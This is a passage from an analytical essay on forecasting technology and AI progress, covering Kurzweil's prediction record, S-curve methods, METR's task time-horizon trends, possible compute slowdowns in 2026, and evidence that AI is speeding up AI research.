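Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar use has done much worse. They calculated that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027, but warned that they had no good error estimate for this. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. They contrasted their figure with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar panels produce 16 percent of electricity in 2050, and that scenario now looks too low. Solar costs fell at least as fast as their trend while use fell far behind the forecast, which is a problem for anyone who infers a transformed society directly from cheaper computation.

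*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, forecasts the use of technologies from 120 historical growth records. When Wagenvoort tested the method on past data, its ranges were well calibrated, meaning that a 90 percent range contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. But the ranges can be very wide. The 90 percent range for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference. Wagenvoort kept only technologies that had completed an S-curve, so this dataset, like the earlier one, leaves out those that failed partway.

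### Kurzweil's record

Ray Kurzweil has published enough predictions with specific dates for others to check them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail.

Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October he had increased the total to 147, of which he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

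Outside scorers were much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, working through the statements in random order. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a different website, was stricter than the first.

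In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide about 10 percent.

| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
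| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from how he interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. He also counted as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, while citing a forecast that one important type would have 6 percent of the chip market by 2015.

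The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives the forecast a score of 50 percent, even though it got the interesting part wrong.

Even a fair percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong considers a score of 30 percent much better than chance, but when readers asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression. In a 2022 review of well-known forecasters, the software engineer Dan Luu scored Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7 percent accurate. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and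 bets against other people's rash ones.

The predictions also tend to fail together. The 34 volunteers' ratings agreed perfectly on only five of the statements about 2019. All five were false predictions about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could fool people into thinking someone was in the room. One late technology made a whole group of predictions wrong, so the 105 statements amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

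Random shocks don't fully explain this record. If Kurzweil's dates had been right on average, the volunteers should have marked about half of his predictions true, because those would have arrived on time or early. Their scores for 2009 are not far below half, but their score for 2019 is only 24 percent, so his longer forecasts were probably biased toward early dates. His defenders suggest that he is right about what will happen but ten years too early. Scorers could test this by rating the 2019 predictions again in 2029. If the score were still low then but high in 2039, developments would instead have taken twice as long as he expected.

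At least one shock helped him. He had expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The prediction was false in 2019 and came true for a while in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

Kurzweil considers the curves in his books more important than the individual predictions. The price-performance curve has a better record than those predictions, but by 2023 it was still a hundred times too high. That error equals about nine years of progress at the actual doubling time of 16 months, in a forecast spanning roughly two decades. The miss is about 2.6 standard errors if correlated shocks are as large as those for transistors, and about 1.5 with the larger shocks typical of technologies that improve this fast. Bad luck could therefore account for the shortfall, but a simpler explanation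 is that the doubling time did not keep shrinking as Kurzweil expected.

He also conceded to his critics that medicine had historically made linear progress because it depended on "accidental discoveries", but he thought this had changed now that biology was becoming an information technology. In 2001 he had said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. That acceleration did not happen, and Luu points out that the true figure in 2001 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up.

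### The critics' forecasts

Kurzweil's critics have made fewer checkable predictions, but some of those were wrong too. Modis's S-curve for American internet use had a ceiling of about 72 percent, which would have left about 28 percent of Americans offline. By 2023, surveys found that only about 5 percent of adults did not use the internet.

Wagenvoort shows that standard methods of fitting an S-curve tend to put the ceiling too low, even after 30 percent of the growth has happened. Internet use was well past that stage when Modis published his estimate in 2012, so the shape of his curve may have mattered more than this bias. The logistic curve is symmetric, so growth slows in the same way that it sped up, but Wagenvoort found that technologies usually spread asymmetrically. If growth slows early but continues gradually toward its ceiling for many years, forecasters who fit a symmetric curve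 will mistake the slowdown for the end of growth.

Alfred Nordmann chose a better target as his example of "mindless extrapolation", the speed at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer. This rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about one five-letter word, in 2006, and enthusiasts expected it to match the speed of speech by 2020. They had already allowed for some slowdown, since the speed had doubled about every 11 months and at that rate would have reached an ordinary speaking speed of 160 words a minute by about 2013.

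Nordmann was right about the date. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University reported that a paralyzed man with electrodes in his brain could write 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words, by imagining that he was writing by hand. In 2023 two Californian teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, but got about one word in four wrong. The higher speed, reached three years after the enthusiasts' deadline, is half that of conversation. In 2024 another team reported about 97 percent accuracy in everyday use, but at only about 32 words a minute.

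Nordmann's reasons for doubt have held up less well. He thought that sending signals would remain tedious because it took so much concentration, and that faster communication would require a much better understanding of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. Researchers got around this by recording the signals the brain sends to the hand or mouth and training neural networks to turn them into text. From 2006 to 2023 the top speed rose about 78-fold, doubling every 2.7 years. That is about a third of the pace the enthusiasts had extrapolated from, but it is still exponential growth, and far more than anyone would have expected from his criticism.

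## AI forecasts after Moore's Law

Some arguments for a Singularity don't depend on Moore's Law or any other hardware trend. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so it would still apply if transistors had stopped shrinking years before that machine was built.

### Self-improving machines

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers divided this argument into three steps. He expected people to build a machine as intelligent as a human within centuries. He expected a machine more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and soon afterward one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

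The second step requires a method that engineers can keep improving. A company that trains a neural network can use more data or a better design next time. Engineers who copied a brain one cell at a time without understanding it might not know how to make a better one, which is a weakness in Kurzweil's preferred route.

The third step works only if the gains don't shrink too quickly, and nobody knows whether they would. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent, the 25th successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each gain is half the size of the last (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point.

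Chalmers made every step conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build better machines. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) lists the three kinds that Chalmers discussed. A disaster could wipe out the researchers, governments or others could actively prevent the research, or those able to do it might not want to, which Chalmers called disinclination. Hutter agrees with him that disinclination is the most likely of the three, though not very likely. Chalmers treated diminishing returns separately, because they could stop an intelligence explosion even if everybody were trying to cause one.

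This argument avoids part of the critics' objection. Chalmers doesn't rely on a chart, so nobody can accuse him of picking data points to fit a trend, and he mentions setbacks. But he doesn't say how long they might last, so his argument is almost useless for setting a date. It would be consistent with a ban that delayed the first step by 30 years. Accidental discoveries matter most in the first step. Chalmers thought that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, and the missing software might depend on an idea that nobody is looking for.

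Hutter also describes a version of the argument, which he credits to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that starts from Moore's Law. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines as capable as those researchers then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter remarks that Moore's Law would then imply its own breakdown, through acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect. He accepts that the laws of physics would probably prevent a literal infinity.

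The acceleration depends on how much of the work of improving chips is thinking. If half of each two-year doubling is spent on design and the other half on building factories and testing chips, faster thinking can shorten only the first half. The doubling time then falls from two years toward a minimum of one. Growth is faster but still exponential, so there is no singularity.

Economic growth has sped up abruptly before. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Forecasters who extrapolated either of the earlier trends would have badly underestimated the growth that followed. Even a long, smooth trend can therefore change unexpectedly in either direction.

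### Training compute and time horizons

Forecasters who rely on trends now mostly use newer trends than the growth in transistor counts. One is training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months. Most of the growth came from higher spending, since the amount of computing power a dollar buys grew much more slowly. Continued growth therefore depends heavily on investors' willingness to keep paying.

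The other trend is the task time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

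METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is

1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s),

where h is the time horizon and s measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If s is 1, the system has an 80 percent chance on tasks a quarter as long as h, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks about a hundredth as long. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not the time the AI spends on it, which is usually several times shorter.

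In March 2025, the best models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take people about 50 minutes. This time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the measure in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The revision hardly changed the estimated doubling time since 2019, but reduced it from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Part of this apparent speedup came from the choice of tasks. The revised set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent.

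The choice of starting year matters as much here as it did for Moore's Law. In February 2026 METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table extends each of METR's three trends from that estimate, counting a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
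| Since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

Even a forecast's starting point is uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. That range covers 3.7 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days, measurement uncertainty alone could move a forecast date by up to 16 months. The interval was wide because METR had too few hard tasks. The model solved some of the longest ones, which made it difficult to find an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an early estimate for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

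In November 2026, METR responded to this problem by using much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. The short record remains a problem because, under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a ten-year forecast from seven years of data has a standard error about 40 percent larger than one from 40 years of data.

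### Tidy tasks and real work

A more basic criticism is that METR's tasks don't resemble most work. They are self-contained, and a computer can check nearly all the answers. METR agrees, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do all jobs. Its contractors also start each task without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knew the project might be much faster. In later work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. It also found that AI systems scored much lower when people judged the whole result.

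In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with figures from inside two AI companies. He finds that on real work, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measure and a general index of AI ability were 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of that gap was predictable, because METR had recognized that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than its contractors. That would leave a factor of about three or four to explain. When growth is fast, a constant gap also makes less difference to a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take less than two years at 131 days each. But Naam also finds that between June and October 2026 the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. If that continues,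 the gap will widen, and a date based on METR's trend will be too early for real research. Five months is a very short record, though, and researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

The weaknesses are clearest where success depends on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a computer can mark the answers, but they can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong.

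Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such chart can show how fast AI is improving. A degree is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has a scale with equal steps for AI ability. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good. This objection is more damaging to claims about intelligence in general than to a narrower forecast, such as when an AI system will complete a month-long programming task, because people can check whether that has happened.

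METR says it draws an exponential rather than an S-curve because it found no sign of a slowdown in the data, and because small changes in early data lead to very different estimates of where an S-curve would level off, a problem that Sandberg and colleagues described.

### If the growth of compute slows

METR's straight line comes from a period in which compute grew steadily, so the line alone can't show what would happen if that growth slowed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model to estimate this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

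They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use it. Algorithms improve when companies run experiments, which also need compute. The rate of improvement is proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, and the horizon keeps its past relationship to compute, then

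future growth of the horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of the horizon ÷ past growth of compute).

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. On a logarithmic chart, the horizon rose with training compute in a fairly straight line, with some flattening among the largest models. They consider this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

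They then used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. With a slowdown of this kind, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away would then take five years instead of three and a half, and one 12 doublings away would take 12 years instead of seven.

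The delays could be shorter or longer than Whitfill and colleagues estimated. Their estimates use the trend since 2019, but models since 2024 have improved about twice as fast. If that pace lasts, AI systems will reach many milestones before the slowdown begins, and the delays will be shorter. The estimates also rely on OpenAI's projection, which is a company's plan for rapid growth. A financial crisis or a ban could slow the growth of compute sooner and more sharply, which would make the delays longer.

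The model also rules out an intelligence explosion by assumption. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so a million AI researchers would make no difference unless they had more computers to run experiments on. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts would fail if AI labor could drive progress without more compute. In an appendix, they extend the model to include human researchers, and adding researchers then partly offsets a slowdown in compute.

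### The shocks of 2026

Three possible sources of such a slowdown appeared in the fall of 2026. The first was a drop in technology share prices. The Nasdaq Composite, a US stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5 and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

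A fall in share prices leaves existing computers running, but it matters if companies then find it harder to raise money for new ones. The recent pace of spending would be difficult to sustain even in a good market. According to Powell, *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble*, capital spending at five large American technology companies rose from 8.1 percent of their revenue in 2023 to 34 percent in 2026. If the ratio quadrupled again in the next three years, their capital spending would exceed their revenue by 2029. As with Moore's projection of chip sales overtaking the world economy, growth has to slow before that point.

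Electricity is a more physical limit. The International Energy Agency's November outlook projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), which implies growth of about 16 percent a year. The agency says that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are slowing construction. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centers than the grids can support, and they will not build them all.

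Training compute can grow faster than total electricity use for a time, because chips become more efficient and developers can devote more of them to one model. But compute can't keep quadrupling every year for long on 16 percent more electricity. The outlook supports Whitfill and colleagues' assumption of a slowdown, though not its timing.

The third shock would be political. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. This is what Chalmers meant by active prevention. The bill would go much further than the stem-cell limits of 2001, which restricted federal funding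 but not private research. Developers abroad could continue, as stem-cell researchers did, but they would need advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. A company can support a slowdown and still race ahead if it expects its rivals to do the same.

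In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that slowing AI development would achieve much. He calculates that if an explosion would otherwise begin in 2028, halving the pace would postpone it only to about 2030. This is correct if the explosion is two years away. If it is 20 years away, halving the pace would delay it by another 20 years, so the value of a slowdown depends on the disputed forecast of when the explosion would begin.

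### Whether cheap computation transforms the economy

Forecasts of compute usually start with how much developers will supply. In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Singularity has been postponed* that demand matters just as much. The post republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He returned to the subject a month later in *The singularity and the knife-edge*.

His argument concerns the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If a 1 percent fall in price leads people to buy about 1 percent more, elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same. With a constant elasticity of e, spending changes in proportion to

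price^(1 − e).

Suppose computing accounts for 5 percent of the economy and its price falls a thousandfold. If the elasticity, e, is 0.8, spending falls by three quarters, to about 1 percent of the economy. If e is 1.2, spending quadruples to about 20 percent. A small difference in elasticity therefore determines whether computing becomes a minor expense or grows into a large share of the economy. Quiggin says that elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which has kept the industry's share of the economy roughly constant.

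If superintelligent systems arrive, Quiggin expects AI to grow so fast that it takes over the economy. If they don't, he expects it to transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He also expects that investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centers. In November he thought the second outcome was a bit more plausible, but said nobody could be sure.

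Spending is an imperfect measure of how much a technology changes people's lives, since a very valuable technology can be very cheap. Elasticity can also change, because a model that can do a new kind of work attracts customers who wouldn't have bought the old model however low its price. But Quiggin has identified a setback. If customers don't spend enough, companies can't pay for the next round of growth in compute, and the time horizon would then grow more slowly too, even without a ban, fraud or technical failure. The acceleration in Kurzweil's model also depends on rising spending, and he gives no reason why customers must keep spending more.

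### When progress beats the trend

A trend line doesn't predict surprises, good or bad. The most important recent surprise may be that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of test results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

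METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, their estimate could be consistent with a much smaller overall speedup. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

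Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, as several did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

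Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two substantial caveats from METR. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. It fits less well with an 80 percent share for AI.

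In an earlier and more direct test, AI models made only small improvements. *METR introduces a new metric* (The Decoder, July 2026) described a contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, with most of their time going on ideas that fail. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two improved the speed by only about 1 and 1.5 percent. But the models started from the contest's 78th record, which people had already optimized heavily, so few easy improvements were probably left. Anthropic's researchers have also had stronger models since then.

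The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speedup for the year, only 1.15 to 1.3 times, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process Good described, could be less than a year away. METR's figure doesn't establish this, because a doubling of speed could be an early stage of an explosion or a single gain that levels off once AI has taken over the parts of the work it does well. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

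The estimate also challenges Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the horizon can't keep growing faster unless compute does. The model could still be right if experimental compute grew faster, since METR excluded only training compute. If AI labor caused the faster growth, a slowdown in compute would slow the horizon's growth less than they calculated. The two effects could also cancel out. If AI doubled the growth rate and scarce compute halved it, AI would go on improving at its earlier pace, and neither change would be visible in the smooth line on the chart.

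Faster research on AI may not bring equally fast progress elsewhere. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

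These are the scientists' own impressions, and two of the three organizations sell or develop AI. Still, an AI company has no obvious reason to exaggerate a growing backlog. The backlog also affects how many accidental discoveries AI is likely to produce. Goodyear's rubber, Fleming's mold and the oxide on silicon were all accidents with physical materials. If AI multiplies hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, such accidents will become more common only as fast as experiments do.
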